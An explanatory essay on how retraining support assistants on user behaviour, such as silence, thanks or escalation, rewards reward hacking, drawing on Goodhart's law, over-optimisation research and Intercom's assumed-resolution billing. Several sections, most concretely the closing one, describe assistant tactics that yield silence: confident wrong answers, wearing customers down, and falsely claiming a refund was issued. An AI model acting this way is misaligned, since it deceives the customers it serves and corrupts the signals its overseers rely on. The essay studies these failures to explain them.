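# How retraining AI assistants on user behaviour, such as abandonment or escalation, can reward the wrong conduct

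## How assistants are retrained on what users do

Retraining on user behaviour means improving an AI assistant with records of what its users do, such as whether they keep writing, leave, react with an emoji, keep the code it wrote for them or ask for a human. The company turns these records into rewards or training examples for the next version of the model. The records are only indirect evidence of whether the assistant helped, so training can increase the user behaviour it rewards while the assistant becomes less helpful.

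Suppose a broadband customer writes in the company's support chat that the connection has been down since morning. The assistant, which runs on a large language model (a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece), suggests unplugging the router for thirty seconds and waiting for a green light. The customer answers "ok, trying that" and never writes again. The company's log contains three messages with their times, but no rating and no request for a human. It would look the same whether the connection came back, the customer phoned the company instead, or the customer gave up.

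The *true outcome* of a support chat is whether the customer's problem was solved, regardless of what was logged. A *proxy* is anything measurable that the company uses in its place, and a *user-behaviour signal* is a proxy based on what users do. An *abandonment* is any case in which a user stops writing, satisfied or not. It is also a *give-up* if the problem is still unsolved. If the company counts an abandoned chat as solved because the customer asked for nothing more, it has recorded an *assumed resolution*. The chat also raises the company's *containment rate*, the share of conversations that end without an *escalation*, which is a transfer from the assistant to a human.

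### The retraining loop

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account of such a loop at Meta. It describes fifteen successive versions of a model that plays invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The product is closer to entertainment than to support, and its stated goal is engagement, but a support company would go through much the same steps.

The company serves one version of the assistant to users and logs what they do. The log is too large to use whole, so Meta's engineers filter it for privacy and safety, remove near-duplicates, and adjust the mix so that at least 10% of the samples are first turns of a conversation and no single character supplies more than 3%. Next they turn behaviour into labels. For one signal, the label is 1 if the user writes again within ten minutes of a response and 0 if not. They train a model on the labels to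 predict the signal, use its scores to pick out responses worth imitating, and update the assistant. They test candidate versions offline and then in a seven-day *A/B test*, which assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares what they do. Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after the public launch raised engagement over the baseline. The new version goes live, and its conversations fill the next log. Meta went through fifteen versions in under two years. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the code editor Cursor can complete the cycle in about five hours.

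The ambiguity of the router chat enters the training data when the chat is labelled. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) express the problem using the example of a user who copies an answer: Y = Y\* × T. Y\* is 1 if the user liked the answer, T is 1 if the user was inclined to act on that liking, and Y is 1 if the user copied the text. The log contains only Y. A copy therefore shows that the user liked the answer, but the absence of a copy shows very little, because the user may have disliked the answer or may have liked it and moved on. The share of non-copiers who liked the answer also varies by topic, because people copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy a line from a casual chat, however much they enjoyed it.

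A labelling mistake affects later rounds of retraining, because each round uses logs from the version that the previous round produced. If the labelling wrongly marks a certain kind of reply as good, the next version writes more replies of that kind, and its logs contain more of them with the same label.

### From labels to a changed model

In the mathematics of training, an assistant is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response based on the conversation so far. Retraining changes those probabilities.

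*Supervised fine-tuning* changes assistants by imitation. Engineers collect conversations whose responses they consider good and adjust the model so that those responses become more probable. The researcher Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models that the calculation usually leaves out the user's messages, so the model learns how to respond and not how to ask. When engineers select conversations by user behaviour, a response counts as good if the behaviour suggests that it was. A company that fine-tunes on every chat without an escalation will include the router chat, and the next version will be slightly more likely to give the same advice, whether or not that advice worked.

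Users react only to responses they have seen. To score any others, engineers train a *reward model*, which predicts a signal or a preference. For a yes-or-no signal, it outputs a probability p, and training minimises the penalty −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)], where s is 1 if the signal occurred and 0 if it did not. This penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the signal is that the user continues, a prediction of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1 when the user continues and 2.3 when the user leaves. Where paid raters have compared two responses, the usual reward model scores each one and uses the difference to calculate the chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response. A lead of one point corresponds to a chance of about 73%. Engineers can then use the scores to help choose examples for fine-tuning. In *rejection sampling*, they draw several responses to the same message, keep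 the one with the highest score and fine-tune on it.

*Reinforcement learning* uses the score more directly. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The method's great advantage is that nobody has to supply a good answer in advance. But this also means that training can produce kinds of responses no user has ever reacted to, and the reward model's scores for those are guesses.

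Engineers commonly restrain this process with a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is how much higher a response's log probability is under the new policy than under the starting model, averaged over responses that the new policy generates. It is zero if the policy has not changed. Training then maximises the reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets how strict the penalty is. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert derives the policy that does best under this rule. It multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one.

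In an invented example, the starting model answers the complaint about the router with a diagnostic question 90% of the time and a cheerful sign-off 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the sign-off one point higher. The best policy signs off 23% of the time with β at 1, and 86% of the time with β at 0.25. The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved from the starting model, so it doesn't account for whether the user's router works.

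Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for training tool-using agents drop the penalty altogether. One reason is that a program can often verify the result of such work, and Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to exploitation than reward models. This reason does not apply to training on a customer's silence, because a program cannot verify what the silence meant.

### What the signals can mean

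Most signals have an obvious interpretation that is often right. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, then complains that they said yes or no only, which shows that the response ignored an instruction. But complaints can have other causes, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines two of them, badly written requests and refusals by the model. Han, Chen and colleagues trained a Meta chatbot on heart reactions and observed in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) that people often use a heart to close a conversation warmly. The table gives the usual interpretation of each signal and one alternative.

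| Signal | What companies take it to mean | What else it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving | The user got what they came for | The user gave up |
| Continuing | The reply was engaging or useful | The reply failed and the user is trying again |
| Escalation | The assistant failed | The case needed a human, such as a refund that only staff may approve |
| Recontact: the same user returns about the same problem, on any channel, within a set time | The earlier conversation did not solve the problem | The advice worked and the user has reached the next step |
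| Emoji reaction | The user liked the reply | The user is saying goodbye |
| Follow-up message that complains or corrects | The reply was wrong or ignored an instruction | The original request was unclear |
| Kept edit: code from the assistant that stays in the project | The code was good | Nobody has noticed the fault yet |

After a response, a user either leaves or continues, and the table lists a favourable reading of each. Which one earns the reward depends on the product. A support company may count any customer who leaves without asking for more as a success. A label like Meta's rewards a response when the user sends another message within ten minutes, so the last response before the user leaves scores 0. Under that label, the advice to the router customer would have scored 0 if the customer had read it, fixed the connection and left without replying. The customer's reply, "ok, trying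 that", earns the advice a 1 if it came within ten minutes, even if the router still didn't work.

### Why companies want the data anyway

Data on user behaviour is easier to collect than ratings. Users must interrupt what they are doing to give a rating, as Wang and colleagues point out, whereas their clicks and copies are logged without any extra effort. Behavioural data is also plentiful. Each training cycle at Cursor uses billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

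The better argument for training on real use is that the model learns from the judgement of the people it serves. Han and colleagues object that paid raters follow guidelines written by researchers, while users have their own goals and values. For example, a rater who compares two answers about a router isn't trying to fix one. Simulating users is also difficult. Jackson and colleagues find it much easier to simulate the computer on which a coding assistant works than the person who directs it. Training on real use removes the errors that come from simulating that person.

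Lambert's *Over Optimization* lists closing the tab, asking for a new answer and sending an angry message as evidence that might bring training closer to what users want, but warns that a more specific reward can also give reinforcement learning more to exploit. At Meta, Nie and colleagues kept raters' comparisons as the main reward because the user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. They tried five signals but used only two, whether the user continued and whether they gave a thumbs-up, and only to select examples for fine-tuning. They say that how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning is an open question.

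### Reporting, choosing and training

A company can report a measure such as the abandonment rate, use it to choose between versions of an assistant, or train the assistant on it. These uses differ greatly in how strongly they push the assistant towards behaviour that improves the measure.

A containment rate on a dashboard changes the assistant only when people act on it. A manager whose bonus depends on the rate may hide the button that calls a human, for example, but nothing adjusts the assistant's replies automatically.

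When developers use a behavioural signal to choose between versions of an assistant, the winner may owe part of its lead to replies that raise the signal without helping anyone. This risk is limited, though, because there are few candidates and engineers may have built them with other aims. Han and colleagues took ten past versions of a Meta model, none of which had been optimised directly for heart reactions, and had a reward model predict how often each would receive one. Across the ten versions, the average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in live A/B tests. This is good evidence that the reward model can forecast hearts for models of that kind. It does not establish that hearts track the true outcome, and it provides little evidence about models trained to raise the reward model's score.

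Training optimises for a reward far more strongly than choosing between releases does. When the same team trained with this reward model as one of three, they kept the best of four candidate replies, using batches of 128 over on the order of 10,000 steps. If each item in a batch is one prompt, that comes to roughly 1.3 million selections across the three rewards, compared with a handful when a company picks a release. Any feature of a reply that raises the score even slightly therefore has many chances to spread. A company that picks every release by one metric and builds each on the last is also optimising for that metric, though slowly, so its assistant can drift in the same direction.

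### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Economists met this problem decades before AI assistants were retrained on user behaviour. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts that early research had suggested a fairly stable relation between the quantity of money and economic output in Britain, which made the quantity of money look like a useful guide for government policy. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart described how such relations failed. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies it as the first paper to mention what became *Goodhart's law*. In the wording that Lambert quotes, any pattern that economists observe in their figures "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

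The best-known version of Goodhart's law is broader: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in a glossary of open scholarship, quotes this sentence from a 1997 article on auditing in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who adapted a phrase of Keith Hoskin's. For an assistant, the regularity might be that customers mostly stop writing once their problems are solved. This can be true in last year's logs and still fail once training rewards the assistant when customers stop writing. The failure may not be immediate. Lambert describes a typical course in which the true objective improves along with the proxy for a while, then declines as the proxy keeps rising. Training past that turning point is called *over-optimisation*.

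*Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the reward without improving the true outcome. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) takes its title from another name for much the same thing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a classic case. The company trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress towards the finish. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, but the program learned to circle in a lagoon and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the program scored on average 20% more than human players.

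Krakovna and colleagues place the fault in the specification rather than in the learning algorithm. They add that a stronger algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so a reward that was adequate for one generation of models may not be adequate for the next.

An assistant talks to the people whose behaviour sets its reward, so it can influence that behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that can satisfy drivers by giving them useful directions, or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Similarly, a support assistant could be rewarded for getting a customer's router working, or for persuading the customer that nothing more can be done.

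## Why a signal that tracks quality stops tracking it under training

Suppose the broadband company rewards its assistant whenever a customer says thank you, because in last year's chats customers with a working connection did so far more often than customers without one. Goodhart's law predicts that this pattern will weaken once the company trains on it, but doesn't explain why. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often operate together, but they differ in how much harm they can do and in whether more data helps.

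### Regressional: selecting for luck as well as quality

Selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Say the company has 100 standard replies to connection complaints and uses thanks to estimate how often each reply solves the problem. By chance, some replies will have gone to more polite customers than others. The highest-scoring reply is therefore likely to be a good one, but it is also likely to have gone to more than its share of polite customers.

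Let V be the true value of a reply, measured from the average, and let X be independent noise. The signal is U = V + X. If V and X both follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the best estimate of V from a signal u is a fixed fraction b of u. To find b, choose it so that the leftover V − bU has no correlation with U. This requires Cov(V, U) = b × var(U). The covariance of V with V + X is just var(V), because X is independent of V, and var(U) is var(V) + var(X). Normal variables with no correlation are independent, so the leftover averages zero whatever the signal, and

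E[V | U = u] = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

If the replies' true solve rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the fraction is 25/125, or 0.2. A reply that scores 20 points above average has an expected solve rate 4 points above average. The best-scoring of the 100 replies will score about 28 points above average, and its true solve rate will be about 5.6 points above average. With 1,000 replies to choose from, its score will be about 36 points above average and its true solve rate about 7.2. The company will overestimate the solve rate of the reply it picks by more, but that reply will still be better than the one it would have picked from 100.

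Gao, Schulman and Hilton conclude in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that under these assumptions the true value always rises with the proxy. Regressional Goodhart therefore wastes some training effort but cannot make the assistant worse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest variant to beat, since anyone who knows the two variances can discount the score accordingly.

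### Extremal: leaving the range of the old data

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the assistant into a range where the old relation between signal and goal no longer holds. This can happen because the relation was only approximate, which Manheim and Garrabrant call *model insufficiency*. For example, if replies in the old logs contained at most two reassuring sentences, and customers expressed thanks more often after two than after none, a reward model may extrapolate and give its highest scores to replies that consist almost entirely of reassurance. Gao and colleagues report a similar problem with length in other experiments, where their optimised models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

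The relation between a signal and quality can also hold throughout the old data and change outside it, which is a *change in regime*. Suppose the company notices that customers who thank the assistant sooner had received clearer instructions, so it rewards fast thanks. If a router takes two minutes to restart, a customer who says thanks after three minutes may well have a working connection. But thanks after twenty seconds cannot depend on the result, because the customer has not had time to try the advice. Training that keeps shortening the delay will eventually push it below two minutes. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can be abrupt.

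### Causal: raising the signal by another route

A signal that correlates with the goal is useful for training only if the actions that raise the signal also advance the goal. In the router chats, a repair leads customers to believe the problem is over, and they say thanks because they believe it. The assistant can produce the same belief without a repair by announcing that it has reset the line and everything should work now. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an *intermediary intervention*. In *metric manipulation*, the assistant changes the signal directly, for instance by asking the customer to type "thanks" to close the chat, which also does nothing to restore the connection.

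A signal can also track quality only because the two share a cause. Easy faults lead to both short chats and solved problems, so a company that picks the shortest chats from its logs will find many satisfied customers. Training the assistant to keep chats short does not make the hard faults any easier to solve. Collecting more of the old logs does not expose the error, because nobody was deliberately shortening those chats.

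### Adversarial: people who respond to the measure

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with different goals reacts to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the supposed example of colonial India, where the British offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. A support company could create a similar incentive if it treated complaints as evidence of bad replies and training taught the assistant to stop the complaints by offering vouchers. Customers who discovered this would have a reason to complain when nothing was wrong, and complaints would become a poorer guide to reply quality.

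An assistant could take the same role if it had its own goals and considered the scoring when choosing its answers. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) conjecture that beyond some level of capability, systems move from exploiting gaps in their evaluation to degrading the evaluation itself, but they offer only a partial formal analysis. Ordinary training is enough to produce the other three mechanisms, without any intention on the assistant's part.

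### When nobody can hack a proxy

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when an imperfect proxy can be safe to optimise. It calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no such switch exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

This is a much stricter condition than it sounds. In the invented figures below, thanks ranks the three replies in the correct order.

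| Policy | Problems solved | Customers who say thanks |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask a diagnostic question | 60% | 60% |
| Always advise a restart | 40% | 50% |
| Always sign off cheerfully | 0% | 0% |
| Ask a diagnostic question 75% of the time, sign off 25% | 45% | 45% |

If an assistant moves from the mixture in the last row to always advising a restart, thanks rise by five points and solved problems fall by five points. The proxy is therefore hackable, even though it never ranks a worse reply above a better one.

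A signal can stop tracking quality under training because a policy's expected reward is an average over its replies, weighted by how often it gives each one. Two measures can therefore rank the replies in the same order but rank policies differently, if they differ in the relative sizes of the gaps between replies. If the sign-off counts as zero, restart advice scores two-thirds as high as the diagnostic question on problems solved, but five-sixths as high on thanks. A policy that asks the diagnostic question with a probability between those two fractions, and otherwise signs off, solves more problems than one that always gives restart advice but gets fewer thanks.

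Skalse and colleagues prove the general result for any set of policies in which training can adjust all the probabilities at least slightly in every direction. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. In the support example, the rate of thanks would have to equal a positive multiple of the solve rate plus a constant, for every possible reply. Real user-behaviour signals are unlikely to meet that condition. The same theorem applies to policies that already score close to the maximum, so considering only those doesn't help.

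For any finite list of policies that differ in what they do, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that some imperfect but unhackable proxy exists. They describe a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it leaves out the kitchen, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks a robot that cleans only the attic above one that cleans both other rooms. A company choosing between four finished releases could therefore have a safe proxy, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that the company's own signal is one.

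The theorem removes the guarantee of safety, but it cannot be used to predict how much damage a particular training run will do. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they concede that their definition may be too strict. In the table, an assistant fully trained to maximise thanks always asks the diagnostic question, which is also the best policy for customers. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. By that standard, the thanks signal is not hackable in this example, though a company that stopped training at the wrong moment could still do harm.

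### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured this failure in 2022, using models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

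They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n* sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward R followed

- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α determines the gain from optimising and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. In the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the reward peaks at d = 2.5 and the gain is gone by d = 5. Halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. In the reinforcement learning formula, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

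The researchers found these formulas by trying different curves rather than deriving them from a theory, but the best-of-n formula, chosen using data with n up to 1,000, went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β and therefore a later decline. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since regressional Goodhart cannot produce one.

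A company that trains on thanks faces two possible gaps. Its reward model's predictions can differ from the thanks customers would actually give, as the proxy differed from the gold model. Customers' thanks can also fail to reflect whether their problems were solved. Gao and colleagues measured the first kind of gap but acknowledge that they did not capture the equivalent of the second, between the labels and what people really want.

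Lambert describes a similar pattern in an earlier test with human preference data. Researchers trained separate reward models on two halves of the data and optimised an assistant against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, the assistant's gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, so dropping the separate reward model does not remove the problem.

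Checking the reward model on fresh examples from the old logs does not remove over-optimisation. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, distinguishes over-optimisation from *overfitting*, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised assistant becomes better at earning the proxy reward on both old and new examples. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple example in which the reward looks predictive before training, but training lowers the share of outputs that people would truly accept.

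Companies that retrain in a loop can also train a new reward model in each round. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold reward. Because this term is logarithmic, going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining reward models on updated human feedback slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains. Gao and colleagues' calculation assumes that each round brings new labels from the true objective. New records of thanks update the reward model's predictions of thanks but don't directly show whether anyone's connection works.

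### Why a KL penalty can fail

Engineers use a KL penalty to try to keep the policy where the reward model's errors are small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely when the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential.

The penalty depends on how much the policy's probabilities change, and making a very rare event somewhat less rare adds little to it. Suppose the chance that a reply's score exceeds its true value by more than t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one reply in a billion. A policy that produces them in one reply in a hundred gains at least 10 points of average reward, for a KL divergence of only about 0.15. A policy that produces errors above a million in one reply in 100,000 gains at least as much, for a divergence of about 0.0003.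 With ever rarer and larger errors, a policy can reach any average reward with almost no divergence, while nearly all its replies stay the same and customers get no more help than before.

If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, the same gain of 10 would require a divergence of about 10 in both cases. Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty raises true value without bound when the errors are light-tailed like this and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) draws a similar distinction without language models. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of Goodhart's law, but errors with a thicker power-law tail than the goal's can make proxy and goal negatively correlated among the highest scores.

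For a support company, the risk depends on how it turns behaviour into a number. Whether a customer said thanks is a label of 0 or 1, and the predicted probability of thanks stays between those values, so this particular failure cannot occur. A reward equal to the number of messages a customer sends, or the minutes spent in the chat, has no upper limit, and a few extreme chats could dominate it. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the problem, but that clipping a reward can introduce other errors when the extremes matter.

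Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of random and model-written sequences with language reward models and searched for inputs with unusually high rewards, but did not find the extremes that the theorem requires. The reward models appeared light-tailed, so heavy tails probably do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true value, so features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse.

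A signal can mislead training even if its errors average zero at every level of quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, users' thanks measure the quality of very good and very bad replies exactly, but are noisy for middling ones. If the noise is large enough, nearly all the highest scores go to middling replies that were overrated by chance. Strong selection then favours those replies over the best ones, whose scores contain no error.

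### Paying for the measured task

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment. Employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and their staff respond strongly to incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, built a model that could account for this. In the model, an employee divides effort between several tasks, and a bonus for a measurable task draws effort away from the others. If the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer may do better to pay no bonus.

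Wang and Huang apply this model to AI. They assume that an answer has several separate qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the system has limited effort to divide among them all. For an assistant, the limit might be on computation, or on how long a reply a customer will read. They then prove that the system puts too little effort into the qualities that the evaluation leaves out.

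Rewarding an assistant for customers' thanks can make it warmer but less useful, even if it uses no tricks and says nothing false. Suppose a support reply needs both warmth and careful diagnosis, and each adds value equal to the square root of its share of the effort. An even split is best, with a total value of 1.41. Now suppose the company rewards thanks, and thanks depend only on warmth. If the reward and the company's real aims influence the assistant equally, it puts 80% of its effort into warmth and the total value falls to 1.34. If the reward has nine-tenths of the influence, warmth takes 99% of the effort and the total value falls to 1.09.

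Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as assistants gain tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and many pairs can go wrong in ways that neither tool does alone, such as when an assistant runs a line test on one account and then issues a refund on another. Unless the company's spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, it will check a shrinking share of qualities.

Their conclusion that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium, not a bug that engineers can correct, goes further than their theorem supports. The theorem compares the trained system with an ideal division of effort, not with the system before training, so an assistant can fall short of the ideal and still have improved. In their model, all qualities also compete for the same limited effort. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that multitask theory also allows for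 *complementary* tasks, where effort on one makes effort on another easier. If clear instructions both please customers and help them fix the router, rewarding thanks may also improve diagnosis.

### How long a proxy keeps helping

Training on an imperfect proxy often works for a long time. Gao and colleagues' curves rise before they fall, and Lambert reports that the preference-training stage of Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe, improved mathematics, coding and instruction-following as well as chat. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment with hand-made proxy rewards in which optimisation did not lead to reward hacking in four of nine settings. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the shape of the curve depends on the kind of error in the proxy. A score that is too high by the same amount for every response never changes which responses are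 selected, while other errors can make the true reward decline from the start.

Errors among a proxy's highest scores do little harm early in training and a great deal later. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how different errors affect the best policy under a KL penalty. When proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that policy takes about 15% of its responses from the top-scoring tenth if the penalty strength β is 1, and about 63% if β is 0.1. With a proxy that reversed the order of the best responses, results looked acceptable at first and then collapsed. With one that ranked the top tenth correctly and misjudged the rest, results soon came close to the best possible. A company that rewards thanks should therefore worry more about what its most-thanked replies are like than about whether the signal is right on average.

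More data also helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) extend the work of Gao and colleagues by asking how far training can go with a given number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation risks fitting the proxy's errors. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the divergence that the data can support and raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

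They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. This is strong evidence that the peak gain grows slowly, at a logarithmic rate, but weaker evidence that it follows the square root of log M.

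In these experiments, every label came from the true objective, with at most random noise added. Labels from user behaviour also contain systematic errors, which limit how long training helps, and more data does not remove that limit. Random differences in which replies went to polite customers average out over many chats. But if many customers thank the assistant before they have tried its advice, a reward model trained on a million more chats will only predict these early thanks more accurately, and training will favour the replies that encourage them.

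## When a user's silence is counted as success

Many customers never thank the assistant, whether or not it helped them. If a customer leaves without asking for a human, support companies commonly record the chat as an assumed resolution. They would do the same for a chat that ends with "ok, trying that".

Counting silence as success can easily be right, because people who have what they need often leave without a word. Search companies used to make the opposite mistake and treat a search without a click as a failure. In 2009 Li, Huffman and Tokuda, researchers at Google, pointed out that some of these searches had succeeded because the results page contained the answer, as it might for a weather query. They called this *good abandonment* and found more of it on phones than on computers. An analyst can often check for it by comparing the search with the results page, but a support log doesn't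 record whether a repair worked if the customer does it after leaving the chat.

### Intercom's definition

Intercom sells other businesses a support assistant called Fin and charges them for results. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* gives a price of $0.99 per resolution, whether confirmed or assumed. In a *confirmed resolution*, the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks" or "That helped". In an *assumed resolution*, the customer leaves after that answer without requesting further assistance, which includes asking a follow-up question or asking for a person.

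Intercom does not charge for a customer's silence if Fin only responded to a greeting or if Fin's last message was a clarifying question. It also deducts the resolution if the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. But Sher confirms that if a customer is frustrated with Fin's answer and just leaves, this counts as an assumed resolution and the business pays for it. The business pays nothing if Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a human.

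The deduction is useful but narrow, because it applies only when the customer returns to the same conversation. If the customer phones or opens a new chat the next day, the resolution still counts. Osmundsen (2026), in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, asked Intercom on its customer forum to report how many users open a new conversation within a chosen time. Intercom marked the request, which concerned reports and not billing, as released in June 2026.

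Public evidence on how often the assumption fails is anecdotal. Wright (2026), in *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved*, accepts that some assumed resolutions at one business are genuine but writes that "a lot of them are not". Osmundsen says the rule is common in the software industry but not a very safe indicator. Neither gives a rate, and businesses that are happy with the rule have little reason to post about it.

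Confirmed resolutions are better evidence, but Osmundsen notes that a customer may confirm a fix and later find that it did not work. Software also has to identify which replies are confirmations. In *Was that helpful?* (2025), Intercom used a separate language model to check how two classifiers had labelled 5,000 replies. According to that model, about one in seven of the replies that each classifier labelled positive were not positive. In one chat, Fin offered to pass a customer to a human who could unlock a card. The customer wrote "Yes please", and one of the classifiers recorded this as approval of Fin's answer.

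### Two assistants

Suppose a company replaces assistant A with assistant B. Assistant A solves 60% of cases, and 40% of the customers whose cases it doesn't solve leave silently. Assistant B solves only 50% of cases, but 90% of the customers whose cases it doesn't solve leave silently. The company counts every solved case and every silent exit as resolved.

| Share of all conversations | Assistant A | Assistant B |
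|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | 60% | 50% |
| Problem unsolved, customer leaves silently | 16% | 45% |
| Problem unsolved, customer asks for more help | 24% | 5% |
| Measured resolution | 76% | 95% |

Measured resolution is 19 points higher with B than with A, but true resolution is 10 points lower. At $0.99 per measured resolution, before any deductions, a thousand conversations would cost the business about $752 with A and $940 with B, although B solves a hundred fewer problems.

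In general, if an assistant solves a share s of cases and a share q of its unsolved customers leave silently, measured resolution is M = s + (1 − s)q. Rearranging gives

1 − M = (1 − s)(1 − q).

The company counts a failure only when a customer still has their problem and asks for more help. It can therefore halve its measured failures by halving the number of unsolved problems, or by halving the share of customers with unsolved problems who ask for more help.

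The incentive to solve problems also weakens as more customers with unsolved problems stay silent. One more percentage point of solved cases raises measured resolution by 1 − q points, which is 0.6 for A but only 0.1 for B. An assistant like B already gets credit for nine in ten of its failures, so training on this label adds little reward for solving those cases.

A deduction like Intercom's narrows the gap between the two assistants but may not change which one scores higher. Suppose that, for both assistants, users return to the same conversation after a share r of silent failures. A then scores 60 + 16(1 − r) and B scores 50 + 45(1 − r). B stays ahead unless r is above about 66%.

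The same false successes can enter the training data. If the company fine-tunes on every chat it counted as resolved, before any deductions, failures make up 21% of the examples from A's log and 47% of those from B's.

### Conduct that produces silence

Nine in ten of the customers whose problems B doesn't solve leave without asking for anything more. An assistant can get this result by giving confident wrong answers, because the customer leaves before discovering the error. If the assistant says engineers will repair a fault in the area by six o'clock, a customer whose own router has failed will probably stop writing and wait. An assistant that admits it does not know the cause invites another question or a request for a human, and it would lose the reward in either case.

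An assistant can also wear customers down by asking for the account number again, suggesting another restart and linking to the same help page. If 30% of the customers who are still stuck give up after each round, 83% will have given up after five rounds and 92% after seven.

An assistant can end a chat at once by falsely saying it has completed an action. A customer who reads that it has issued a refund has no reason to write again until the money fails to arrive, perhaps a week later. By then the company may already have used the chat as a training example.

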